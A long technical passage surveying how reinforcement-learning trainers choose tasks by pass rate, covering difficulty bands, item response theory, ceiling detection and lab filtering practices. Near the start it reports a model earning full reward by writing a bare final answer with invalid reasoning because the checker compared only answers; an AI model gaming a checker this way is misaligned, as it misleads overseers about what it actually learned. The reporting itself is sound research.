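The analogy with testing is weakest here, because an examiner doesn't care whether a question teaches anything. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows that a model can learn to solve a task without learning anything useful. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each of ten easy, ten medium and ten hard mathematics tasks. Training on a single easy or medium task usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard tasks also helped, but many led to much lower accuracy, sometimes lower than before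 training.

The researchers found rewarded rollouts with invalid reasoning in the harmful tasks. On a geometry problem that required working with parallel lines and a labeled angle, the model wrote the answer, 40, with no derivation. The checker only compared final answers, so it gave full reward. As training makes a shortcut like this more common, the pass rate climbs from near 0 toward 1, and when it passes 0.5 the task looks ideal by every formula above.

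### Training on different bands of difficulty

Bae and colleagues tested their theory by training only on tasks whose pass rates fell within a chosen band. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on competition-style mathematics problems for 256 steps. The policy produced 16 rollouts for each candidate task, and the task went into the batch if the share of correct rollouts fell within the band. Sampling continued until the batch had 16 tasks, so every filtered run had full-sized batches, however narrow its band. The table gives the average score over five mathematics benchmarks.

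| Tasks kept | Successes allowed out of 16 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 20.2 |
| All tasks (plain GRPO) | 0–16 | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 1–15 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2–14 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4–12 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5–11 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7–9 | 29.9 |

The score rises as the band narrows to 0.2–0.8 and then levels off. The three narrowest bands differ by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to show which is best. One of the benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points.

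The third row also seems to contain an error. The five individual scores for that run average 28.1, not 27.3. If the individual scores are right, just removing the zero-variance groups produced almost half of the improvement over plain GRPO, and the further gain from 1–15 to 2–14 nearly disappears.

Other runs suggest that the noise is considerable. The average fell below plain GRPO's, to 24.9 when Bae and colleagues removed only the groups with no successes and to 24.2 when they removed only the perfect groups, although removing both kinds at once helped. They interpret this as evidence that filtering has to be balanced between easy and hard tasks. That may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to see why dropping groups without any reward signal should lower the average by up to two points. Random variation between runs could explain at least some of the difference.

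With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO averaged 39.6, removing zero-variance groups gave 39.9, and the band from 0.3 to 0.7 gave 41.8, so here most of the gain did come from concentrating on the middle. But about two fifths of the total improvement came from a single benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 42.2 to 47.0.

Filling a narrow band takes many rollouts. The narrowest filter keeps only tasks with seven, eight or nine successes in 16 rollouts. A task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 has only a 55% chance of landing in that range, so the filter rejects almost half of the ideal tasks. It also accepts about 17% of tasks with a true pass rate of 0.3. In the 3B experiments, training with the 0.4–0.6 band matched plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but Bae and colleagues note that filling the batches can take so many more rollouts that training takes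 longer overall.

Tasks can also be selected only once, before training, by keeping those with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. This gave an average score of 26.3 when the pass rates came from the starting model, the same as without any filtering, and 28.4 when they came from the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Selecting tasks again at every step gave 29.8. Pass rates go out of date as the policy improves, so the starting model is a poor guide to what the policy can learn from later. A stronger model's pass rates may resemble those of the policy later in training, which could be why they worked better.

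### Aiming at one half

In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied difficulty together with batch size and report that tasks with a success rate of roughly 50% were the most sample-efficient. They compared the reward that training reached within a fixed budget of time and compute, using Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The comparisons took about 100,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper.

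Their explanation starts from the best batch size, which was around 8,000 rollouts whether split into 512 tasks with 16 rollouts each or 128 tasks with 64 each. Tasks with a pass rate near 0.5 almost always produce mixed groups even with few rollouts, so a trainer can use small groups and fit more tasks into the batch. This increases the *effective prompt ratio*, the share of sampled tasks whose rollouts earn differing rewards, without reducing variety.

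But this argument doesn't favor a pass rate of 0.5 specifically, since with 16 rollouts the effective ratio is 97% even at a pass rate of 0.8. If having mixed groups were all that mattered, tasks with pass rates anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 would be about equally good. Any extra benefit of 0.5 has to come from the larger advantages in balanced groups, or from something else.

Gao and colleagues turned the finding into a training method. At each step, the method draws 2,048 candidate tasks, and a second model predicts the policy's pass rate on each from the task's text alone. The policy trains on the 512 tasks with predictions closest to 0.5, and the results of those rollouts update the second model. Because the rejected tasks need no rollouts, the method identified suitable tasks on MATH 12.1 times faster than selection with rollouts, and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, another mathematics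 collection.

Gao and colleagues report that with Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, their method scored 88.2 on the MATH500 benchmark, against 86.4 for plain GRPO. With the 4B model on DeepScaleR, it needed 32.8 hours instead of 45.5 and reached a higher average accuracy. Dynamic sampling, which measures every candidate with rollouts and removes the zero-variance groups, reached 87.8 on MATH500, according to Papernotes, 0.4 points behind Gao and colleagues' method. On DeepScaleR with the 8B model, the average scores were 52.0 and 51.5, but Gao and colleagues' method took 41.8 hours and dynamic sampling took 69.5. Aiming for the middle therefore saved a lot of time, because the predictions took little compute, but it hardly raised the final accuracy beyond what a trainer could get by removing the zero-variance groups.

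Papernotes also reports that Gao and colleagues tried other targets, and that accuracy fell as the target moved away from 0.5. This is the most direct support for 0.5 as the optimum, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the predicted pass rates were about as accurate as estimates from three rollouts, which have a standard error of 0.29 when the true rate is 0.5. The tasks selected for a predicted rate of 0.5 therefore probably had a wide range of true rates. Second, the target also affects the prediction model, which learns from a more balanced mix of successes and failures when the target is 0.5. Other targets might have done worse partly because the predictions were less accurate.

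Gao et al. and Bae et al. both compare tasks that differ in more than pass rate, so the harder tasks may also cover other subjects or require longer solutions. Giving the policy hints, or starting it partway through a failed attempt, changes the pass rate on the same underlying problem.

### Does learning carry over to other difficulties?

A policy trained on tasks of medium difficulty must later solve easier and harder ones too. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used IRT to study how far learning spreads across difficulty levels. They took existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, for six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each benchmark, far more than the 114 in Land and Bikel's audit. Kordi and colleagues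 fitted the one-parameter IRT model, sorted the questions by difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins.

They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy usually improved most in bins close to the training bin, and the improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. When Qwen2.5-14B trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it did well on neighboring bins but lost accuracy from about the middle of the range upward. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. The Qwen models were an exception on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they generalized moderately well, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

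Difficulty for models also differed considerably from difficulty for people. The correlation between the number of reasoning steps in a solution and IRT difficulty was −0.08 on MATH, but 0.49 on GSM8K. Sorting tasks by school grade or solution length may therefore produce a very different order from sorting them by model results.

This study is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than about other kinds of training. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, so there were no groups, advantages or pass rates under the current policy. The bins were also small. A tenth of the smallest benchmark is about 76 questions, and five passes over so few could easily narrow a model's abilities, however hard or easy the questions are. Kordi and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), who found that GRPO training on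 the hardest examples consistently beat training on all the data.

Bae and colleagues' results suggest a milder version of the same pattern in reinforcement learning. They split the 3B model's MATH500 scores by the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Compared with plain GRPO, training on the 0.3–0.7 band raised accuracy by about eight points at levels 3 and 4 but by only 1.5 at level 5, the hardest. At level 1, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 83.7%, though that is a difference of only two problems.

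Adding easier tasks can also work better than training only on tasks of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compared the effects of training two Qwen2.5-Math models on easy, medium and hard subsets. Of the three, medium tasks gave the largest gains, easy tasks gave smaller but steady gains, and hard tasks helped least. But training on easy and medium tasks together worked better than training on medium tasks alone or on the full dataset. If a task's value depended only on how close its pass rate was to 0.5, adding the easy tasks should have diluted the training signal. They may have helped by adding variety, or by preserving skills that the medium tasks didn't exercise.

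### How sharp is the optimum?

Even taken at face value, the formulas have a broad peak around a pass rate of 0.5. Item information is 84% of its maximum at a pass rate of 0.3 or 0.7, and 64% at 0.2 or 0.8. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the mean size of the advantage in a large group is 92% of its maximum at 0.3 or 0.7, and 80% at 0.2 or 0.8. Losses are steeper closer to the extremes, with item information down to 19% at 0.95.

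The experiments are consistent with this. Bae and colleagues found no measurable difference between bands as wide as 0.2–0.8 and as narrow as 0.4–0.6, and Gao and colleagues' method gained less than a point of accuracy over one that accepts every mixed group. *CurES*, another study of task selection, argues that filtering tasks to a narrow range wastes computation. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and from models with at most eight billion parameters, so the best range could differ for programming tasks or much larger models.

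A pass rate of 0.5 is a reasonable target for training tasks when pass rates take little compute to predict, but getting from 0.7 to 0.5 isn't worth many rollouts. Pass rates between about 0.2 and 0.8 capture most of the benefit. Within that range, variety, discrimination and the quality of the checker probably matter more than the exact pass rate. It is much more important to notice when a large part of the task pool has moved above 0.9, because the signal disappears quickly beyond that point.

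## How can a trainer tell that a task pool has reached its ceiling?

A task pool reaches its ceiling when the current policy solves most of its tasks almost every time. Usually, the training reward flattens near its maximum, the effective prompt ratio falls, pass rates cluster at 1, and scores on held-out problems stop improving. But each sign can have other causes, and a trainer who misreads them may throw away useful tasks or add harder ones to a run that is failing for another reason.

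### What a flat reward can mean

A task pool can run out of signal while its average training reward is still well below 1, because the average doesn't show how pass rates vary across tasks. Suppose the average levels off at 0.77. If every task has a pass rate of 0.77, only about 12% of groups of eight attempts have identical rewards. If the policy always solves 77% of the tasks and never solves the rest, every group has identical rewards.

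Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. The share of tasks with seven or eight successes in eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, while average success reached only 77%. A trainer can see this shift in a histogram of successes per group of eight rollouts. The relative heights of the bars for seven and eight successes depend on the tasks' pass rates. If every task had a pass rate of 0.9, 43% of groups would be perfect and 38% would have exactly one failure. At 0.99, the figures would be 92% and 7%. Many groups with a single failure therefore suggest that many of the perfect groups come from tasks that aren't yet saturated.

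Trainers who discard zero-variance groups need to record the histogram first, because the average reward of the remaining groups can stay near the middle of its range while the policy masters more tasks. This filtering is a kind of truncation, which discards values above a limit. *Robustness of statistical methods* distinguishes truncation from censoring, which replaces those values with the limit.

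The share of zero-variance groups is one minus the effective prompt ratio. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the advantage collapse rate. Measuring it takes no extra computation, because GRPO already calculates each group's standard deviation. Across 245 training configurations, the average rate over the first 100 steps correlated at −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500. That makes it a useful early warning, but the configurations differed in model size, task difficulty and group size. Larger models generally had both lower collapse rates and higher accuracy, so part of the correlation probably comes from model size.

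The rate also doesn't distinguish groups that are all wrong from groups that are all correct. In one of He and colleagues' runs, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a base model attempted 93 hard operations-research problems eight times each and solved 11 every time, 32 sometimes and 50 never. Only 34% of these groups have reward differences, but the remedy would be easier problems or a stronger starting model, not harder problems. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), by contrast, groups with little reward variation after training were most concentrated where the average reward was close to 1.

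In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes nearly stopping a run because of this confusion. A 32-billion-parameter model was learning hard competition mathematics, and in about 70% of its steps every rollout failed. The average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, so the model still had tasks to learn from. Verma recommends changing the reward if most groups have no variance, and stopping if groups still vary but the average is close to a ceiling. That rule doesn't work well at high pass rates. Verma's example of saturation is a GSM8K run that leveled off at 94–95%. If every task had a pass rate of 0.95, two thirds of groups of eight would have no variance, and following the rule would mean changing the reward instead of stopping. Counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately is more reliable.

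A policy can also get worse while its reward stays flat. One of Verma's search agents earned partial credit for words that overlapped with the right answer. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Aphale and Liu propose entropy as a warning sign of failed training. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In 15 observations of Qwen checkpoints, lower entropy before reinforcement learning went with worse results afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.69). They expect this pattern to hold for other models, but not the exact entropy threshold. A policy that has mastered its tasks may have low entropy too, so low entropy is more worrying when pass rates are also low or falling.

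| | Pool at its ceiling | Tasks out of reach | Failed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance groups | Mostly all correct | Mostly all wrong | Often a growing share all wrong |
| Pass rates on tasks solved earlier | Stay high | Stay about the same | Fall |
| Held-out scores | Level off | Level off or rise slowly | Fall |

### When training and held-out scores disagree

In Chen and colleagues' run, held-out accuracy stopped improving long before training success did. From the fifth pass to the last, success on the training tasks rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, a decline that a trainer tracking only single-attempt accuracy would have missed.

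Test scores can keep rising after training accuracy levels off. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes this in runs on a single task, where training accuracy leveled off within 100 steps. With one such task, test scores rose by 3.4% between steps 100 and 1,540. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, so even a pass rate of 0.99 would have left about ten failures to learn from. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) attributes most of the reported gains to corrected answer formats rather than better reasoning.

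Flaws in the evaluation sometimes make scores misleading. Verma first tested one model with a 512-token limit, which cut off its output before the final answer, and the answer extraction took an intermediate number instead. With a higher limit and stricter extraction, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 problems.

### What eight out of eight proves

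If a task's failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all 8 attempts in a group succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, because the eighth root of 0.05 is 0.688.

| Successes, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
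|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 31% |
| 16 of 16 | 17% |
| 32 of 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 of 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 of 128 | 2.3% |

For larger n the limit is about 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many rollouts.

The share of perfect groups that come from unsaturated tasks depends on the distribution of pass rates in the pool. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks with eight successes in eight attempts would have an average pass rate of 0.9, and only 44% of them would exceed the 15/16 threshold for saturation. That percentage would be much higher if many tasks in the pool had pass rates at or very near 1.

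Skipping a perfect group in one update loses no reward signal. Removing the task for good is riskier, especially if the trainer checks for a perfect group every time the task comes up. A task with a steady pass rate of 0.8 produces a perfect group of eight 17% of the time, so the trainer has an 84% chance of removing it within ten draws. At a pass rate of 0.9, the chance is 94% within five draws. A safer rule would require several perfect groups before removal and occasional retests of removed tasks.

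Being certain about an individual task takes many rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that at a pass rate of 0.1, it takes about ten rollouts on average to see both a success and a failure. By symmetry, the same is true at 0.9, and at 0.99 it takes about 100. Kim and colleagues profiled 7,500 MATH tasks with 128 rollouts each, for a total of 960,000 rollouts, about the same number as in 117 *DAPO* training batches.

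Diagnosing the pool as a whole takes far fewer rollouts than diagnosing each task. In a batch of 512 randomly chosen tasks with eight rollouts each, the share of perfect groups has a standard error of at most about two percentage points. A trainer can therefore be confident that, for example, about half the groups are perfect without knowing which of those tasks are saturated.

### Estimating ability from a perfect score

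Psychometricians have a similar problem when someone answers every question correctly. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* of ability is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. With a perfect score, a higher ability always makes the answers more probable, so the estimate has no finite value. Each right answer adds a(1 − P) to the slope of the log-likelihood, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the probability of answering it correctly. This term is always positive, and there are no wrong answers to offset it.

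On a test of ten items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the maximum-likelihood ability estimate for r correct answers is ln(r / (10 − r)). Nine correct answers give ln 9, or 2.20, but ten give ln(10/0), which has no finite value. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) runs into the same division by zero and removes people with perfect scores. In a study of improvement, this would exclude the most successful participants.

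A *prior*, a distribution of abilities assumed before seeing any answers, makes the estimate finite. *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®* (Chapman, 2022) explains how a set of health questionnaires does this. The scoring program multiplies the likelihood by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes very high abilities improbable, then takes the average of the result. A related method takes the peak instead. For the ten-item test, the peak solves the equation 10(1 − P) = θ, where the answers raise the estimate as strongly as the prior lowers it.

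*Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory* (Warm, 1989) proposes a correction that doesn't require assuming a distribution of abilities. In the one- and two-parameter models, it multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information. Information falls toward zero at very high abilities, so the product peaks at a finite ability. When all items are identical, the correction amounts to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one, so a perfect score on ten items gives an ability estimate of ln(10.5 / 0.5).

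| Estimate of ability | 9 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.20 | Infinite |
| Peak with a prior of standard deviation 1 | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Peak with a prior of standard deviation 2 | 1.78 | 2.65 |
| Weighted likelihood | 1.85 | 3.04 |

In *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, Linacre notes that weighted and ordinary estimates usually differ by less than their standard error. For perfect scores, though, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of method. The estimates in the last column range from 1.63 to 3.04 for the same ten correct answers. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) found the same with real law-school admission data. On a scale from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (mastery), people with perfect scores received estimates of 0.67, 0.75 or 1.00, depending on the estimator.

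Corrections can make estimates less accurate. In one of Choi's simulations, a strong group took the whole test, and the plain proportion correct predicted their true expected score with an error of 0.054. The two models with priors had errors of 0.068 and 0.094 because the priors pulled everyone's estimates toward those of a weaker population. A trainer who runs the same complete test on every checkpoint may therefore do better with the raw pass rate. Ability estimates are more useful when checkpoints face different tasks.

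### Recovering growth from capped scores

Ceiling effects also distort trends, because a capped score rises too slowly. Censored regression, or *Tobit* regression after the economist James Tobin, corrects for this. It assumes that each person has an underlying score y* and that the test records y* up to a cap c, and c for anything higher. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, set out the likelihood, which treats the two kinds of score differently. If underlying scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

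- a score y below the cap contributes the normal density at y;
- a score at the cap contributes the probability of an underlying score of c or more, 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In a hypothetical example, scores are capped at 100, and the underlying scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a mean that rises by 10 points at each of three steps.

| Underlying mean | Share at the cap | Mean of the recorded scores |
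|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 79.9 |
| 90 | 16% | 89.2 |
| 100 | 50% | 96.0 |
| 110 | 84% | 99.2 |

The recorded mean rises by 9.3, then 6.8, then 3.2 points, as if progress were slowing. Tobit regression also uses the share of scores at the cap to estimate the underlying mean. If 84% of scores are at the cap and the standard deviation is 10, the underlying mean must be 10 points above the cap. But if all scores are at the cap, any sufficiently high mean fits the data, so the regression can't estimate the mean.

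Such corrections can be large. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the maximum, and switching to a Tobit model raised the estimated effect of mood before class from 0.28 to 0.63. The two models also handled repeated ratings from the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole change. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* reports that multilevel Tobit models, which account for repeated measurements, recovered the true effects under specific assumptions, while simpler Tobit models did not. It concludes that a test without a ceiling is usually better than a statistical correction.

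Tobit regression is useful in training only where the cap on a score hides a higher underlying value. Wang and Li distinguish such ceiling effects from cases where people have truly reached the highest possible performance. A pass rate of 1 on a single task is a true maximum, since no policy can solve a task more than 100% of the time. Tobit regression could therefore estimate growth in an underlying skill from capped test scores, but an estimated pass rate above 1 would be meaningless.

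These methods can correct an estimate of ability or growth, but they don't give GRPO anything new to learn from. If all eight rollouts earn a reward of 1, their advantages are zero whether the policy's estimated ability is 1.63 or 3.04. In another simulation, Choi raised the ability of the test-takers until 24.7% had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the correlation between true and estimated rank fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 with both ordinary IRT and Choi's bounded scale because, as Choi explains, no model can separate people whose answers are identical.

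### A gauge for the whole pool

Total item information can summarize the state of a pool in a single number. In the one-parameter model, a task with pass rate p has information p(1 − p). *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses this quantity to choose test questions for a data-analysis agent that its developers keep changing. Adding it up over all tasks gives the pool's total information at the policy's current ability. Dividing that total by 0.25, the most one task can contribute, gives the equivalent number of tasks with a pass rate of one half.

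The table uses an invented pool of 1,000 tasks, of which 200 have difficulty −2, 600 have difficulty 0 and 200 have difficulty 2.

| Policy's ability | Average pass rate | Total information | Equivalent tasks at p = 0.5 | Effective prompt ratio, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.5% | 32 | 128 | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 192 | 768 | 85% |
| 2 | 82% | 117 | 466 | 61% |
| 4 | 96% | 32 | 128 | 21% |

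As ability rises from 0 to 4, the pool loses five sixths of its information. Unlike the effective prompt ratio, total information doesn't depend on group size, so trainers can use it to compare runs with different group sizes. But neither measure distinguishes a pool that is too hard from one that is too easy. The first and last rows have equal information, although one policy fails nearly every task and the other solves nearly all of them, so a trainer also has to check the average pass rate. Total information also doesn't account for differences in discrimination.

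A trainer can calculate the total without an IRT model. Aphale and Liu show that the expected reward variance in a group of g rollouts is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, so multiplying the observed variance by g/(g − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of a task's information. With k successes, the estimate is k(g − k) / (g(g − 1)). For example, six successes in eight rollouts give 12/56, or 0.21. Each estimate is rough, but the errors largely cancel over hundreds of randomly drawn tasks.

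Information predicted from a fitted IRT model is less reliable near the ceiling. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fitted such a model to the answers of 12 language models on 29,309 benchmark questions. At the ability of the strongest model, 88.0% of the questions had almost no information (below 0.0001), compared with 70.2% at the ability of the weakest. These figures treat each question's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty lowered them to 6.5% and 9.3%, respectively.

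The difference is so large because information shrinks exponentially as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. A question with a discrimination of 2 and an estimated difficulty six units below the model's ability has an information of about 0.000025. If its true difficulty is equally likely to be three units higher or lower than estimated, its average information is 0.005, about 200 times as much. With only 12 models to estimate from, errors in difficulty are probably common, so a task with a predicted information of zero may still be useful.

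However, averaging doesn't show which of those tasks are useful. Mandujano Reyes also used both kinds of estimate to select small sets of questions that should reproduce the models' overall ranking, and neither reliably beat random selection. That test was easy for random selection because the overall ranking came from the same fitted model. A trainer near the ceiling can more safely use predicted information to choose which tasks to try again, then use new rollouts to decide which to remove.

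## How do training teams filter and order tasks by pass rate?

Most teams that describe their training data in detail measure how often some model solves each task, then leave out tasks with very high or very low pass rates. Some teams measure once before training, some measure again between stages, and some use the rollouts that training already produces. Later measurements describe the current policy better, but they take up generation time during the run.

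A task's pass rate is its difficulty in classical test theory, calculated for a single test taker, the model. Hambleton and Jones's main objection to classical statistics is that they depend on who takes the test. This objection also applies to pass rates, and it is more serious in training because the aim is to change the model.

### Filtering before training

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a filter with two graders. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems, removed those a program can't check reliably, such as proofs, and then filtered the remaining 501,000 by difficulty.

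1. Mistral Large 2, an older and weaker model, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems it never solved and those it solved at a high rate.
2. Mistral used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. This model served only as a grader.
3. The new grader attempted the whole original collection, again 16 times per problem, including the problems that step 1 had removed. Mistral dropped the easiest and the unsolved ones.
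4. Mistral also dropped problems where most of the grader's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, because the key was then probably wrong.

This left 38,000 problems, or 7.6% of those that entered the difficulty filter.

According to *Magistral*, the weaker grader alone would have thrown out many hard problems as unsolvable. In the one-parameter IRT model, a grader solves a problem three units above its ability 4.7% of the time, so it has a 46% chance of failing all 16 attempts. A grader three units stronger solves the same problem half the time, so its chance of failing all 16 is 1 in 65,536.

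A weak grader is a poor judge of which tasks are too hard, but it can find tasks that are too easy, because a stronger model will usually solve any problem that a weak one solves nearly every time. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, used weak graders mainly to find easy tasks. They trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, but measured difficulty with two versions of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which attempted each mathematics and programming task 8 times and each science and logic task 16 times. They used the results to remove tasks that were too easy at various stages of training.

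Step 4 of Mistral's filter also has a counterpart in testing, where a test designer checks the answer key when the best students all give the same "wrong" answer. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on a larger and newer reasoning model, adds such a check. Microsoft AI sorts problems into difficulty brackets using the pass rates of four models of different strength. If the strongest model rarely solves a problem, a judge model compares that model's most common answer with the official one, presented in random order. Microsoft AI drops the problem if the judge picks the model's answer and otherwise keeps it as genuinely hard. Mistral's simpler rule would also remove problems on which the grader consistently makes the same mistake, and those could be very useful for training.

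Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, filtered 8,033 physics problems, many with diagrams. They had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that can read images, attempt each problem 72 times. They removed problems with a pass rate above 0.7, partly because training on easy problems makes a policy's answers lose variety faster. If Qwen never solved a problem, Gemini-2.5-Flash checked it for missing values or mismatched pictures and rewrote it if it was unclear. They excluded problems that Gemini couldn't repair.

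With 72 rollouts, the standard error of a pass rate of 0.7 is 0.054, about half what it would be with 16. But the pass rate applies only to the grader. Luo and colleagues used the same difficulty limits for both models they trained, the larger of which has 235 billion parameters. If those limits refer to the small grader's pass rates, as they seem to, the tasks were probably easier for the large model than those rates suggested, even before training.

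### How quickly a pass rate goes stale

The one-parameter model also predicts that each unit of ability the policy gains multiplies its odds of passing a task by e.

| Pass rate when measured | After a gain of 1 unit | After 2 units | After 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

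A gain of two units is realistic for a full training run. The AIME 2024 mathematics competition score of Mistral's larger model, Magistral Medium, rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. That would be a gain of 2.0 units if all the problems were equally difficult, but their difficulty varies, so the actual gain was probably larger.

After a gain of that size, a task that started just below a limit of 0.7 has a pass rate of about 0.95, and most of its groups of eight contain no failures. To keep every task below 0.8 at the end of training, the starting limit would have to be about 0.35. A trainer who filters only once should therefore set the limit based on the pass rates expected by the end of the run, or measure pass rates with a model that resembles the policy later in training. Mistral's second grader had already gone through reinforcement learning, so its pass rates probably stayed useful for longer.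 This is consistent with Bae and colleagues' finding that a one-time filter helped when a larger model supplied the pass rates but not when the starting model did.

### Filtering between stages

Mistral trained Magistral Medium in several stages and made the data harder as the model improved. For later stages, it removed problems the model had completely solved and added harder ones that earlier filters had excluded. Adding tasks back matters as much as removing them, because a task with an initial pass rate of 0.02 can reach 0.13 if the log-odds of success rise by two.

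Luo and colleagues lowered their upper limit on pass rate from 0.7 to 0.5 after the first stage. In the third stage, they also admitted problems with a measured pass rate of 0. If the limits refer to the original measurements, lowering the upper limit mostly compensated for the policy's improvement. A task measured at 0.5 reaches 0.7 after a gain of 0.85 units, so for a policy that had improved by that much, the upper limit on its current pass rate would still be 0.7.

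Answer length and scores both rose clearly when training included the harder tasks, but in a comparison run without them, answer length stagnated and scores hardly rose. The main runs also allowed longer answers in later stages, and the larger model's final stage used groups of 16 rollouts instead of 8. The harder tasks may therefore account for only part of those runs' progress.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a more gradual method. NVIDIA had about 350,000 tasks in domains including mathematics, programming, science questions and tool use. After training the model on worked examples, NVIDIA measured its pass rate on every task, removed the tasks it solved every time, and arranged the rest into a curriculum.

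Each batch contains a fixed share of tasks from every domain. Within a domain, the trainer picks tasks so that their measured pass rates follow a bell curve around a target. For example, with a target of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about two thirds of the tasks would have pass rates between 0.5 and 0.7. The target falls at a constant rate during training, so the batches move from easy tasks to hard ones.

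The schedule is in effect a forecast of how fast the policy will learn. Suppose the policy's ability rises steadily by two units, so that by the end, tasks with an original pass rate of 0.12 have a pass rate of 0.5. Lowering the target linearly from 0.5 to 0.12 would then keep the actual pass rate close to 0.5 throughout. Halfway through, for example, the target would be 0.31 and the actual pass rate about 0.55. But the tasks become too hard if the policy learns more slowly than expected, and too easy if it learns faster.

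When progress levels off, NVIDIA corrects the forecast by measuring the tasks' pass rates again with the best version of the model so far, then builds a new curriculum from the results. The new pass rates also show whether the plateau comes from tasks that are too easy or too hard.

NVIDIA also compared the curriculum with random sampling on the same mix of domains. The model made stable progress in several domains with the curriculum, while random sampling favored easy tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones effectively. The test started from an intermediate version of the model, so it doesn't show how much the curriculum added to the final one.

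### Filtering during training

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling doesn't require a separate measurement of pass rates. The trainer discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and keeps drawing tasks until the batch contains 512 mixed groups. The pass rates are always current, but the trainer has to generate all 16 rollouts for a task before it can discard it.

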